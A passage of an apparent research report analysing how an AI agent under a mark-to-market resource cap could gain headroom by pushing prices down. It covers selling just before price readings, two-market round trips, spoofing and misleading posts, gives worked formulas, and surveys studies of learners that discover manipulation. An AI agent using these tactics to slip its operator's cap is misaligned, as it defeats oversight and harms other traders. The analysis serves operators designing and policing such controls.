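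With reserves of 1,000 each, the same purchase moves the price only to about 0.52. The reserves serve as the measure of market depth. Because they are known exactly, anyone can calculate a trade's immediate impact from the reserves and the size of the trade, without estimating volatility or a constant.

The formula also shows how far mark-to-market value can differ from the money spent. The trader in the smaller market paid 50 for shares worth 57.7 at the new price and 41.7 at the old one. In the larger market, the corresponding figures are 51.2 and 48.8.

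But the rule fixes only the immediate effect. What happens to the price next depends on how other people respond.

### Random trades in 817 prediction markets

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested this on Manifold, a prediction-market site that uses a generalized form of the constant-product rule and had about 10,000 active users at the time. Users bet in a currency, Mana, which they could buy at 100 to the dollar. They could not convert it back into money, but they could donate it to charity at the same rate.

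Rasooly and Rozzi chose 817 markets with yes-or-no questions, each with at least 10 traders. They left out markets where moving the price by 5 percentage points would have cost more than 200 Mana, or $2. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they assigned each market at random to one of three groups. In one group they bought "yes" shares until the price rose by 5 points, in another they bought "no" shares until it fell by 5 points, and in the third they did not trade. They recorded every market's price each hour for 30 days, collecting about 600,000 prices. Because the assignment was random, any lasting difference between the groups had to come from the bets and not from any insight behind them.

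Just after the bets, average prices in the "yes" and "no" groups were 10 points apart. The gap was about 7.5 points after a week and 6.9 after 30 days. Because the effect was still so clear, Rasooly and Rozzi checked again after 60 days and found a gap of 5.6 points (standard error 1.4), so more than half the effect of a single bet costing at most $2 remained. Among the 771 markets whose questions were still open by then, the gap was 5.9 points.

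Earlier writers had mostly concluded that other traders quickly reverse the effect of such bets on prices. In a racetrack experiment by Camerer, for example, the effect of random bets on the odds seemed to vanish within 20 minutes. But Camerer cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes, and Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the bettors may also have broadly agreed on what the odds should be.

In their own model, a bet that pushes the price up gives everyone who thinks the new price is too high a reason to bet against it. But these traders are averse to risk and have limited money, so they don't push the price all the way back. In a simulation with 11 traders whose beliefs were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, prices recovered only about 40 percent of a 5-point shock before settling. Adding traders made the recovery faster and more complete. If the traders adopted the market price as their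 own belief, the price didn't recover at all. This is an extreme form of the inference in Kyle's model, except that here the trade carried no information.

The bets had a more lasting effect on prices in some markets than in others. Rasooly and Rozzi split the markets at the median of each of several measures of activity. They also compared questions that appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, with those that did not. The table gives the gap between the "yes" and "no" groups after a week, in percentage points. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the feature were unrelated to how long the effect lasts.

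| Feature of the market | Gap where it is high or present | Gap where it is low or absent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in the 24 hours before the bet | 4.9 | 8.1 | 0.04 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 | 0.10 |
| Number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 | 0.06 |
| Total trading volume | 6.9 | 8.1 | 0.19 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 | 8.4 | 0.07 |

Recent trading and an outside source of estimates were associated with the smallest remaining price gaps. All five differences are in the direction the model predicts, but only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. These features were not randomly assigned, so they may not be what made the markets resistant. Even in the busiest markets, a clear effect remained after a week.

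Manifold later introduced Sweepcash, a currency redeemable for dollars at about one to one, and Rasooly and Rozzi used it to test whether real money would make traders correct prices more fully. Between December 2024 and February 2025 they moved prices up or down by 4 points in 110 Sweepcash markets, spending an average of $15.72 per market. On each of the next six days, prices were higher in the markets they had pushed up than in those they had pushed down, though the initial gap of 8 points shrank substantially. The reversal looked faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure. Real money made no obvious difference to the size of the reversal, which was about 43 percent with Sweepcash and 51 percent with Mana among markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours.

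These markets were small, averaging 27 traders in the main experiment and 14 in the second. The same sum of money would move the price much less in a large market. However, Rasooly and Rozzi expect that a price change of a given size would last longer in a large market, because it costs more to undo and because an expensive bet looks better informed, though they have not tested this. In markets for physical resources, unlike betting markets, a higher price for processor time encourages suppliers to provide more, which should help bring the price back down.

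### Reading the price later

Waiting before reading prices reduces the effect of the agent's trades, but by less than an operator might hope. In the 500-unit example, the agent's purchases raised the price from $10 to $15. Suppose that increase faded at the rate measured for orders in US shares, although none of those orders would have moved a price nearly so far. At the end of the day, the price would be $13.33 and the holding would count as $6,667. Several weeks later, the holding would still count as $5,833, compared with $5,000 if the agent had never affected the price.

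The lasting part of the impact also limits what the agent can gain by buying slowly. By buying in small lots, the agent could get close to 700 units under the $7,000 mark-to-market cap, instead of 474, but only if the price recovered fully after each lot. If a third of each lot's impact never faded, the agent would have to stop at about 585.

An agent can gain room under the cap by moving prices even if it doesn't intend to manipulate them. Suppose an agent with 500 processor-hours sells 100 of them because it has finished a job, and the price falls from $10 to $9. If a third of that drop remains a month later, its other 400 hours count as $3,867 instead of $4,000, which gives it $133 of headroom. If an agent trades every day, its new trades move the price before the effect of earlier ones has faded, so the operator can't get a price free of the agent's influence by waiting.

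## Lowering the measured value on purpose

People who manipulate prices usually want their assets to look valuable. A fund whose assets rise in price reports better returns, and a borrower with more valuable collateral can borrow more. An agent under a mark-to-market cap has the opposite incentive, because it gains headroom when its holdings look cheap. An agent that sells spare processor-hours may lower their price and gain headroom by accident, but it could also sell them just to push the price down.

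### Selling just before the price is read

Suppose an agent has no cash and holds 1,000 units of a resource at $10 each, under a cap of $10,000, so it has no headroom. Once a day the operator reads the market price and calculates the total. Until the next reading, the agent may take in new resources up to the headroom it had at the last one. As before, each unit sold lowers the price by one cent and each unit bought raises it by one cent.

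Shortly before a reading, the agent sells 100 units, and the price falls from $10 to $9. It receives an average of $9.50 per unit, or $950, and its remaining 900 units count at $9 each, or $8,100. The total is $9,050, which leaves $950 of headroom. At the old price, its cash and remaining units would still total $9,950, so the agent has lost only $50 on the sale. The other $900 of headroom comes from the 900 units it kept, each of which now counts for a dollar less.

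A customer then pays the agent $950 for some work, money it would otherwise have had to turn down. After the price returns to $10 by itself, the agent buys back 100 units. Its purchases push the price up to $11, so it pays $1,050 for units it sold for $950, a loss of $100. When the price settles at $10 again, the agent has its original 1,000 units and $850 in cash, which puts it $850 over the cap. To stay over the cap, it has to repeat the sale before every reading, at a cost of $100 each time. This is expensive to keep up permanently but cheap for an agent that needs extra resources for only an afternoon.

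The same calculation works for any sale. Let P be the starting price, Q the holding, s the number of units sold, and λ the fall in price per unit. After the sale, the agent has s(P − λs/2) in cash, and the rest of its holding counts as (Q − s)(P − λs). Subtracting both from the original PQ gives

headroom = λs(Q − s/2)

If the price recovers fully before the agent buys back, the agent sells at an average of λs/2 below P and buys at an average of λs/2 above it, so

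cost = λs²

Dividing the first by the second gives the headroom per dollar of cost:

(Q − s/2) / s

| Units sold out of 1,000 | Headroom | Cost of the round trip | Headroom per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $99.50 | $1 | 99.5 |
| 50 | $487.50 | $25 | 19.5 |
| 100 | $950 | $100 | 9.5 |
| 200 | $1,800 | $400 | 4.5 |
| 500 | $3,750 | $2,500 | 1.5 |

The ratio rises with Q because the lower price applies to the whole holding, while the agent incurs a cost only on the units it trades. If the agent held 2,000 units under a cap of $20,000, selling 100 would create $1,950 of headroom for the same $100. Creating $950 of headroom would require selling only about 48 units and cost about $23. Manipulation gets cheaper as the agent accumulates more of a resource, which is when the operator most needs the cap to work.

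Market depth does not affect the ratio, but it does affect how much a given amount of headroom costs. In a market twice as deep, the agent with 1,000 units would have to sell about 213 of them to gain $950 of headroom, at a cost of $226. In a market ten times as deep, selling all 1,000 units would create only $500 of headroom.

Selling the first few units costs almost nothing, so in this simple market some sale is worthwhile even if the agent values headroom only slightly. Real markets also have fees and a gap between the bid and the ask, which wipe out the smallest gains. A 2-cent gap would add $2 to the cost of trading 100 units.

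### When the price does not recover

The $100 cost depends on the price returning to $10 before the agent buys back. If the price stays at $9, the agent's purchases raise it back to $10 at an average of $9.50 per unit, so the agent spends the same $950 it received for the units and loses nothing. The agent could also wait to buy back, since the headroom lasts as long as the price stays down.

If only a fraction r of the fall has reversed when the agent starts buying back, the cost is rλs². If a third of the fall has reversed by the end of the day, as with large orders in US shares, buying back then would cost about $33, and buying back a minute after the reading would cost much less. A slow recovery therefore harms the operator by keeping the reading distorted for longer and making the distortion cheaper to create.

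An agent can also save money by using two markets. The law article *Benchmark Manipulation* points out that a published benchmark is often based on a small share of all trading, so a manipulator can trade one way where the benchmark is measured and the other way elsewhere. Suppose the operator reads the price in one market, and a second market for the same resource is ten times as deep. The agent sells its 100 units in the first market for $950 and buys 100 in the second for $1,005. This reduces the cost from $100 to $55, and the agent is never without the units for long.

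### How far a trader will push a benchmark

Economists have studied a closely related incentive in markets for *derivatives*, contracts whose payout depends on the price of something else. Many derivatives pay according to a benchmark, so a trader who is *long* gains when the benchmark rises, and one who is *short* gains when it falls.

The contracts often cover far more of a good than the trades behind the benchmark. Zhang (2018), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, gives the example of natural gas at the Houston Ship Channel in Texas, where the benchmark was based on trades of at most about 1.4 million units a week, while the contracts for many delivery months covered more than 75 million. Suppose a trader is long contracts on 10 million units when gas costs $3 a unit. The trader buys 2 million units of physical gas and pushes the benchmark to $5, which adds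 $20 million to the payout. Even if the trader paid $5 for all that gas and could resell it for only $3, the loss would be $4 million.

Zhang's model explains what keeps such trading in check. Traders bid for a good in an auction, and the auction price determines what their contracts pay. Each additional unit of the good is worth less to a trader than the one before, for instance because storage tanks fill up. Let κ be the number of extra units a trader would want if the price fell by a dollar, and d the number of extra units everyone else would supply if it rose by a dollar. At any given price, the trader's best bid asks for

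κ / (κ + d)

extra units for each contract held. When d is large, the trader has to buy a great deal to move the price, and ends up with a pile of gas that is worth little to them.

In a competitive market, d is roughly the sum of all the other traders' κ, so the fraction is roughly the trader's share of the whole market's κ, which Zhang calls the trader's *capacity share*. A trader with a capacity share of 5 percent buys about 50 extra units if long 1,000 contracts, and sells about 50 extra if short 1,000. In a 2021 version of Zhang's paper, with n identical traders, the figure is exactly 1/(n − 1) units per contract. This figure does not change if the good becomes easier for everyone to store, because each trader finds it cheaper to buy extra units but has to buy more of them to move the price.

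Zhang does not discuss resource caps, so the following is an extension of Zhang's model. Suppose an agent holds Q units and values a dollar of headroom at m dollars. When the price falls by a dollar, the measured value of its holdings falls by Q dollars, which frees headroom worth mQ dollars to the agent. A trader who is short mQ contracts would gain the same amount. If the model carries over, the agent should sell about mQ times its capacity share in extra units. For an agent with 1,000 units, an m of 0.2 and a capacity share of 5 percent, that is only 10 units.

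The estimate of 10 units is probably too low for an agent that can reverse its trades. In Zhang's model, the main cost of manipulation is ending up with the wrong amount of the good. An agent that sells 100 processor-hours and buys them back an hour later may hardly notice their absence. In the model's terms, its κ is very large over that short time, and so is its capacity share. When the round trip is the only cost, as in the 1,000-unit example, the best number of units to sell is

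mQ / (m + 2)

With the same m of 0.2, that comes to about 91 units.

The value of m also varies by agent. It is zero for an agent that already has room to spare, and could be high for an agent one processor-hour short of finishing a valuable job.

Zhang's estimates suggest that markets differ greatly in how well competition protects them. Across US futures markets, the largest trader's capacity share ranged from about a tenth to a third. In the London gold auction, even contracts covering 5 to 10 times the gold traded would have added only about 4 to 15 percent to the normal variance of price changes between auctions. The VIX is an index of stock-market volatility calculated from option prices. In Zhang's model, manipulation would create about 22 times as much variance in the VIX as real changes in volatility would, partly because the index includes options that people otherwise rarely trade.

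Zhang also proposes a *manipulation index* as a simple warning sign, calculated from the volume of contracts, the volume of trading in the good itself and the largest capacity share. The square of the index is an approximate upper limit on the fraction of the benchmark's variance that comes from manipulation. According to Chicago Booth's *The Two Big Strategic Mistakes That Investors Make*, Zhang treats an index above 0.7, or a limit of about half the variance, as a sign of possible trouble. London gold, cattle futures and Brent crude oil gave little cause for concern, but the Houston gas contract exceeded the threshold. A market for a specialised dataset or a particular kind of processor time would probably resemble the Houston contract more than London gold.

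### People who wanted a lower price

Manipulators have pushed prices down as well as up. Zhang recounts that in 2005 Energy Transfer Partners entered contracts tied to the Houston gas benchmark, then sold large quantities of gas in Houston to drive the benchmark down. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) fined the company $10 million in 2008.

Company executives often have a similar reason to want a low price on a particular day. A stock option gives its owner the right to buy shares at a fixed price, which companies usually set at the market price on the day of the grant. If an executive receives 100,000 options on a day when the shares have dipped from $50 to $49, and the price then recovers, the dip is worth $100,000 to the executive.

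Some companies used to backdate stock option grants, choosing the grant date afterwards, when they could see which day had the lowest share price. After a public outcry, many began to schedule grants in advance. This prevented backdating, but it also meant that chief executives knew exactly when a low price would benefit them. Daines, McQueen and Schonlau (2018), in *Right on Schedule*, found that share prices tended to do worse than expected before scheduled grants and better than expected afterwards. The pattern was related to how much the chief executive stood to gain and how much influence they had over the price.

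Heron and Lie, in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, cite an earlier study of 2,039 apparently scheduled grants to chief executives between 1992 and 1996. The shares gained almost 2 percent more than expected after the grants, which is worth about $100,000 on 100,000 options at $50. This gain alone does not show that the executives had lowered the price beforehand, because they could also have delayed good news until after the grant. The fall that Daines, McQueen and Schonlau found before the grants makes deliberate lowering more likely.

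The executives had ways to lower the price without selling anything, and a capped agent might too. It could lower the measured value of its holdings, without paying for a round trip, by publishing discouraging test results for a dataset it holds or by delaying the announcement of a large order for processor time. If other traders follow what an agent publishes, the ratio in the 1,000-unit example understates what the agent could gain.

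### Trading at the moment of measurement

Currency traders at several large banks manipulated the 4 pm London fix, the most important currency benchmark, by trading around the time it was calculated. The fix was then an average of prices over 60 seconds. Investors often ask a bank to buy or sell currency for them at the fix, whatever it turns out to be. A bank that has agreed to buy from a client at the fix gains if the fix is low.

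Saakvitne (2016), in *Banging the close*, worked out how a trader with such an order would maximize profit. The trader has to sell a client's currency in T steps, the last of which sets the fix. Each sale lowers the price during its own step, and the price recovers before the next one. The best strategy is to sell equal small amounts in the earlier steps and a fraction (T + 1)/(2T) of the order at the fix. As the number of steps grows, this fraction approaches one half.

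Suppose the order is for 1,000 units at a starting price of $10, there are ten steps, and each unit sold lowers the price in that step by a tenth of a cent. If the trader sells 100 units per step, every unit sells for $9.90 and the fix is also $9.90, so the trader breaks even. If the trader instead sells 50 units in each of the first nine steps, those units sell for $9.95 each. Selling the remaining 550 in the last step lowers the fix to $9.45. The trader collects $9,675 and owes the client $9,450, for a profit of $225.

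A capped agent that has to sell part of its holding anyway could time its sales in the same way. Saakvitne derives this pattern from profit maximization alone. A program that searches for profitable trades might therefore find it without any concept of manipulation, as some learning systems have.

According to the CFTC's findings, which Saakvitne summarizes, the banks' traders also shared confidential client orders with each other and planned their trades together in private chatrooms with names like The Cartel and The Mafia. In November 2014, the British regulator fined five banks a total of $1.7 billion, and the CFTC fined the same five $1.4 billion. In May 2015, four banks pleaded guilty in the United States to manipulating currency markets. The fines and guilty pleas show that the traders tried to move the benchmark, but not how far it moved. Even a market this large, with about $5.3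 trillion traded each day in 2013, can have a vulnerable benchmark if the calculation uses only one minute of trading.

In Saakvitne's model, sharing information is enough to produce stable collusion, even if the traders never agree on a plan or divide the profits. Capped agents that hold the same resource have a similar common interest, because a lower price gives all of them headroom. If ten agents hold 1,000 units each and one sells 100, the seller gains $950 of headroom and each of the others gains $1,000, for a total of $9,950 at a cost of $100.

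### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency platform whose software limited how much each user could borrow based on the market value of their collateral. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to inflate the price of MNGO, the platform's token. He then used contracts on MNGO as collateral to borrow about $110 million from other users. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that he called this a legal trading strategy.

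Eisenberg wanted a high price because a borrowing limit rises with the value of what the borrower holds. An agent under a resource cap would want a low price, because the higher the measured value of its resources, the less it can add before reaching the cap. In both cases, a program multiplies a quantity by a market price and automatically enforces the result, so anyone who can move the price can change how much the program allows. The Mango case shows that this can happen on a large scale with real money, but it provides little evidence about how easily an agent could push a price down.

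A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud and vacated the other two convictions. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) gives two reasons: the government had not sufficiently connected the trading to New York, where it brought the case, and it had not proved that Eisenberg made a false statement. As Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) explains, the ruling left the Justice Department to decide whether to retry him on the two vacated charges.

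Prosecutors appealed the wire fraud acquittal. In a filing dated December 22, 2025, they argued that the word "borrow" implies an intention to repay, and that the platform's user guide described interest and other obligations. The appeal appears to be undecided as of December 2026.

In the judge's view of the wire fraud charge, Eisenberg had not misrepresented the collateral's value, because the platform had measured what it was worth on the market at that moment. The platform also had no terms of service that prohibited what he did. Under a cap, an agent that sells before a reading likewise reports nothing false, because the price is $9 when the operator looks. A rule requiring the agent to report its holdings honestly would not stop it, so the operator would need a rule about the trading itself.

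Eisenberg argued that the platform's code allowed his actions. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes, however, that the court did not accept this defence for trades that affected prices on other platforms. The court judged those trades by their effect on the wider market. A sale that a cap's software permits would therefore not necessarily be lawful.

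### Cost, risk and the law as deterrents

Some scholars think manipulation is largely self-defeating. Zhang cites Hieronymus, who argued in 1977 that it would not survive competition. Zhang also cites Fischel and Ross, who argued in 1991 that competition would probably deter it and that the law should not prohibit actual trades as manipulative, whatever the trader's intent. If an agent sells before every reading, other traders can learn to expect it, buy from the agent at the low price, and sell back to it at a higher one. Their buying also limits the price drop. Other traders should be best able to counter manipulation in busy markets. In small markets, like those in the Manifold experiment, they may undo only part of the change.

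The cost also has to matter to the agent. A person who manipulates a market with their own money bears the loss, but an agent usually trades with its operator's money. A $100 loss deters the agent only to the extent that its instructions or training make it care. An agent told to finish a job by Friday might spend the $100, while one told to maximize profit would compare it with what the extra headroom could earn.

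Manipulators can also lose heavily. In GlobalCapital's *Study Says Options Traders Probably Manipulate Stock Prices*, Crouch, a former head of equity derivatives trading at Lehman Brothers in London, calls manipulation a high-risk strategy because even the largest trader in a market can be overpowered by something bigger. Crouch's example is Nick Leeson of Barings Bank, who temporarily pushed down volatility in the Japanese stock market. The Kobe earthquake then raised volatility sharply, and the losses destroyed the bank.

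Leeson had built up enormous positions that would lose money if volatility rose. A capped agent that sells before a reading takes a much smaller risk. In the 1,000-unit example, it holds 100 fewer units than usual for a few minutes or hours. If unrelated news raised the price by 2 percent in that time, buying them back would cost about $20 more. The risk is more serious if the agent needs the units and cannot get them back, as might happen with processor time during a shortage.

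The law probably deters a software agent least directly, because nobody can imprison it and a person or company would pay any fine. The law does give operators and developers a reason to prevent manipulation, but they have to notice it first. Regulators who notice suspicious trading often struggle to prove a case. Zhang explains that the CFTC's traditional test requires them to show that the accused could influence the price, specifically intended to create an artificial price, and succeeded. Congress has since given regulators broader powers that do not require proof that the price moved. But regulators still rely heavily on emails and chat messages that reveal traders' intentions, and a careful trader can avoid writing them.

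An agent's written reasoning could serve as similar evidence if the operator keeps it. But if the agent learned to sell at a certain time of day because doing so led to better results, there may be no statement of intent.

Zhang suggests a test that does not depend on messages. Regulators could ask whether a trade would have made sense for a trader who held no contracts. Similarly, the operator of a capped agent could ask whether it would have made the same sale without the cap, and could try to find out by running a copy of the agent in a simulated market with the cap removed. A sale that the agent makes only under the cap would be suspicious. The test is harder to apply when the agent has a real reason to sell 100 units that day but chooses the ten minutes before the reading, because the operator would have to compare the timing of many sales to detect a pattern.

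## Learning systems that discover price manipulation

A program can learn to manipulate a price without anyone telling it to. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually favours the ones that bring more reward. If selling just before a price reading brings more reward than selling at other times, training favours it. Researchers have looked for this behaviour in simulated markets, where they rewarded programs for trading profits and put none of them under a resource cap. The experiments can therefore show that programs are able to find manipulative strategies, but not that a capped agent has ever used one.

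### Round trips that make money

A *round trip* is a series of trades that leaves the trader's holding unchanged. In the 1,000-unit example, selling 100 units before a reading and buying them back cost the agent up to $100, so its only reason to do this was to gain headroom. But in some markets, a round trip could make money by itself. *Dynamic arbitrage* is a round trip that starts and ends with no inventory and has a positive expected profit purely because of how the trades move the price.

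In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, Huberman and Stanzl (2004) identified which markets allow an extreme form of price manipulation, in which expected profits grow without limit, even relative to the risk. They proved that if permanent price impact does not vary over time, it must be linear to prevent this, so an order twice as large must move the price exactly twice as far. Temporary impact can take a more general form.

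Suppose the rule is not linear, and an order for 1 unit permanently moves the price by 1 cent while an order for 100 units moves it by only 10 cents. A trader buys 100 units one at a time, which raises the price from $10 to $11 and costs about $1,050. The trader then sells all 100 in a single order, which lowers the price only to $10.90. The sale brings in at least $1,090, for a profit of at least $40. Under a linear rule, the sale would push the price back to $10 and bring in $1,050, leaving no profit.

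The same trick works in reverse, which would suit a capped agent. The agent sells 100 of its 1,000 units one at a time for a total of $950, pushing the price down to $9, and buys them back in one order for at most $910. It now has its original units, at least $40 in extra cash and about $860 of headroom under the cap. In such a market, an agent profits from manipulating the reading instead of bearing a cost that might deter it.

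The square-root law does not by itself create this opportunity, because splitting an order barely changes its impact.

### A learner in a manipulable market

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, built a simulated market that allows dynamic arbitrage and tested whether a learner would exploit it. In each of 21 steps, the price changes according to

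Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + θ · sign(vₜ)|vₜ|^δ + σξₜ

Here Sₜ is the price after step t, and vₜ is the number of units the trader buys, which is negative for a sale. The middle term is the permanent impact, σ is the volatility, and ξₜ is random noise. The trader pays Sₜ₋₁ + κvₜ per unit, where κvₜ is the temporary impact. Tsaknaki and colleagues set θ to 0.0001, κ to 0.0003 and the exponent δ to 0.1. Because the exponent is so low, an order for 15 units, the largest they allowed, moves the price only 1.3 times as far as an order for one.

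Their learner used two neural networks, one to choose each trade and one to estimate the reward that would follow. It observed only its inventory, the step number and the current price. Early in training it mixed purchases and sales. By the end of 500 training episodes, it bought in each of the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last step.

The equations show why this can pay. Suppose the trader buys α units per step. Each purchase raises the price of everything the trader has bought so far, and the final sale moves the price only after the trader has been paid. The expected profit is

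210θα^(1+δ) − 420κα²

The 210 is the sum of the numbers from 1 to 20, which appears because the gain from each price rise is proportional to the growing inventory. The second term is the temporary impact of the 20 purchases and the final sale. With the values above, the best α is about 0.07, which gives an expected profit of about 0.0005. If δ were one half and nothing else changed, this pattern could earn at most about a fiftieth of that. With linear impact, it would lose money at any size.

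The reward explains much of what the learner did. Tsaknaki and colleagues set the reward for each step to Sₜvₜ − κvₜ², which is positive when the learner buys a small amount. This encourages buying even in a market where trades do not move the price, and the requirement to finish with no inventory forces the final sale. Reversing the sign of the first term made the learner trade in the opposite direction, which is equally profitable in this market. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of spontaneous discovery than it appears from the finished strategy, although the learner did learn to keep its trades small enough to make a profit.

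Tsaknaki and colleagues then compared the learner with a trader that knew the form of the price equation but had to estimate θ, κ and δ from simulated orders, and with one that knew the true values. The table gives each trader's average final cash over 1,000 new simulations, in units of 0.0001. For the traders using estimates, the figure is also an average over 100 repetitions of the whole procedure.

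| Trader | High volatility (0.0168) | Intermediate (0.003) | Low (0.002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner, 500 episodes | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Estimates from 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Estimates from 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| True values known | 48 | 25 | 23 |

At high volatility, none of the traders earned a statistically significant profit. At intermediate volatility, the learner earned one, and it beat the trader using estimates even when that trader had ten times as much data. At low volatility, the trader with 5,000 orders estimated the market accurately enough to earn more than the learner, while the trader with 500 still lost money.

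Tsaknaki and colleagues derived only the high volatility level from real price data, for Microsoft shares in April 2018. In their model, volatility does not change a given strategy's expected profit, but it makes the profit harder to detect. In a market as noisy as the one for Microsoft shares, a learner would probably need far more than 500 episodes to tell a good manipulation from luck. The model's market is also artificial because it uses an exponent of 0.1 and makes all of the non-linear impact permanent.

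### Learning to move a benchmark

A capped agent doesn't need dynamic arbitrage, because it can accept a loss on its trades in return for headroom. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, studied a learner with a similar incentive. Their simulated market has one manipulator, many background traders, and a benchmark calculated from the trades. The manipulator has an outside holding whose value depends on the benchmark. The background traders have no stake in the benchmark and follow simple rules that do not adapt to the manipulator.

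Shearer and Rauterberg gave the manipulator either a simple rule of this kind or a strategy produced by deep reinforcement learning. Manipulation reduced the manipulator's gains from trading in the market, but its outside holding more than made up for this. The combined market gains of all the traders fell. Under assumptions that Shearer and Rauterberg call natural, anyone with the opposite outside holding also lost.

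They did not consider caps, but a capped agent is in much the same position as the manipulator. The operator's reading serves as the benchmark, and the units the agent keeps serve as the outside holding.

A manipulator profits directly from moving a benchmark, but headroom under the cap earns an agent nothing until the agent uses it, which would make this kind of manipulation harder to learn. Training would have to connect a sale before the price reading with the reward for a job completed afterwards. This should be easier if readings are frequent and more work is always available.

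Linear impact may not be enough to protect a market in which rules depend on prices. *Optimal attacks* analyses markets where some traders must follow a rule based on sampled prices. A round trip that would normally lose money can be profitable there, because moving the sampled price changes what those traders must later buy or sell. Mark-to-market caps could have a similar effect if many agents were subject to them. An agent that pushed the price down before a reading would give the others headroom, and if they used it to buy, the agent could sell to them at a higher price.

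### Orders that a trader plans to cancel

An agent can also influence a market by displaying orders. *Spoofing* means placing an order with the intention of cancelling it, to give other traders a false impression of supply or demand. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) modelled spoofing with reinforcement learning in *Learning Unfair Trading*, but they supplied the manipulative actions, so the agent only had to learn when to use them.

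Later researchers removed this help. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which a learner rewarded only for profit discovered spoofing when it could place and cancel orders. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, derives mathematical conditions under which spoofing is part of the most profitable strategy for a market maker that tries to avoid holding a large inventory. Under those conditions, any algorithm that finds this strategy will spoof, even though no single action available to it counts as spoofing.

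Cartea and colleagues tested these conditions with Nasdaq data from April 2023. Other traders reacted strongly to displayed orders. In Apple shares, orders for immediate sale arrived about ten times as often when most displayed orders were offers to sell as when most were offers to buy. For every stock they examined, they found a range of tolerance for inventory risk within which an algorithm would learn to spoof. This result assumes that the algorithm's own orders can tip the balance of displayed orders and that it learns well enough to find the best strategy.

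An operator who values holdings at the current bid should account for spoofing. If an agent's large sell offer makes buyers lower their bids just before a reading, the agent gains headroom under the cap without trading. It still risks someone accepting the offer before it cancels.

### Moving prices with published text

A program that can publish text has another way to influence prices. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) let a learner trade shares in a simulated market built from Nasdaq records. At each step, the learner chose how many shares to trade and a number between −1 and 1. A small language model turned the number into a social media post about the stock, with a tone ranging from extremely negative to extremely positive. About once a minute, another trading program sampled recent posts, classified their tone and traded accordingly.

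Byrd rewarded the learner only for increasing the value of its portfolio and did not tell it what either number meant. It learned to choose the tone of its posts so that the other program's trades benefited it. Its profit averaged about $803 a day, 50 percent more than the roughly $533 made by a version that could not post, and it earned more in seven of the nine securities.

These results varied widely. Profits on Apple averaged $893 with a standard deviation of $1,664, and profits on Google fell from $742 to $299 when the learner could post. Byrd measured profits on the same hour of data the learner had trained on. Most importantly, the other program could not learn that the posts were misleading. Byrd suggests replacing it with one that learns, which might begin to ignore them.

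A capped agent could use the same ability to talk down the price of the resources it holds, and a rule restricting only its trades would not prevent this. The effect might be larger if many readers were programs similar to each other. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) argues that one false post can act as a signal to a whole market if it reaches enough trading agents that react alike. However, its simulation does not model how the agents' trades move prices.

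### Several learners in one market

Most of these experiments have a single learner, while a real market may contain many. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) reports unfinished work with Dou and Ji on simulated markets with several learners that can plan ahead. When good news arrived, the learners bought until the price had risen further than the news justified, then sold to traders who follow price trends. They coordinated this trading without communicating. Learners that only reacted to past results did not follow this pattern.

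In other simulations, *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) found that learners made smaller profits when many of them traded together, because each one's random experiments disturbed the prices from which the others were learning. Capped agents that hold the same resource all gain when its price falls, but they may still find it hard to learn a joint strategy.

### Tests of deployed language models

The learners in these simulations were small programs trained from scratch to trade. Most current agents run on language models, whose training already covers what manipulation is and usually includes refusing harmful requests. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in 1,680 simulated trading sessions. The models had legitimate tasks, such as buying a fixed quantity cheaply, and software checked their orders for several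 patterns associated with manipulation.

The only pattern it detected was the *self-match*, in which a trader's new order trades against one of its own earlier orders. Sonnet self-matched in 10 of 30 sessions when it had to offer both to buy and to sell and nothing blocked such orders. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced this to 2 of 30. A model that keeps changing its quotes can self-match by mistake, so a self-match alone is not evidence of attempted price manipulation.

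Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet outright to design a manipulative trading schedule, and it refused all 240 times. This is encouraging, but a model that refuses an explicit request might still learn to manipulate prices if its training rewarded the results. Nandi and colleagues did not train the models on their trading results, and the two-sided task limited the models' inventory by number of units instead of market value.

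Evidence from real markets is even scarcer. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents based on language models, found that measures of whether traders move together exist, but none of the studies it reviewed had applied them to agents trading live.

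## Whether a small agent can be treated as unable to move prices

An operator could reply that only large agents can manipulate prices. An agent with a few hundred dollars' worth of resources should not change the price of processor time. If B is low enough, the cap itself keeps the agent too small to influence the prices on which the cap depends. The reply has four steps:

1. An agent that holds at most B dollars' worth of resources cannot place orders worth much more than B.
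2. Orders of that size are small compared with the trading in every market where the agent holds something.
3. Small orders barely move prices.
4. So the agent's conduct barely affects its measured total, and B permits nearly the same resources whatever the agent does.

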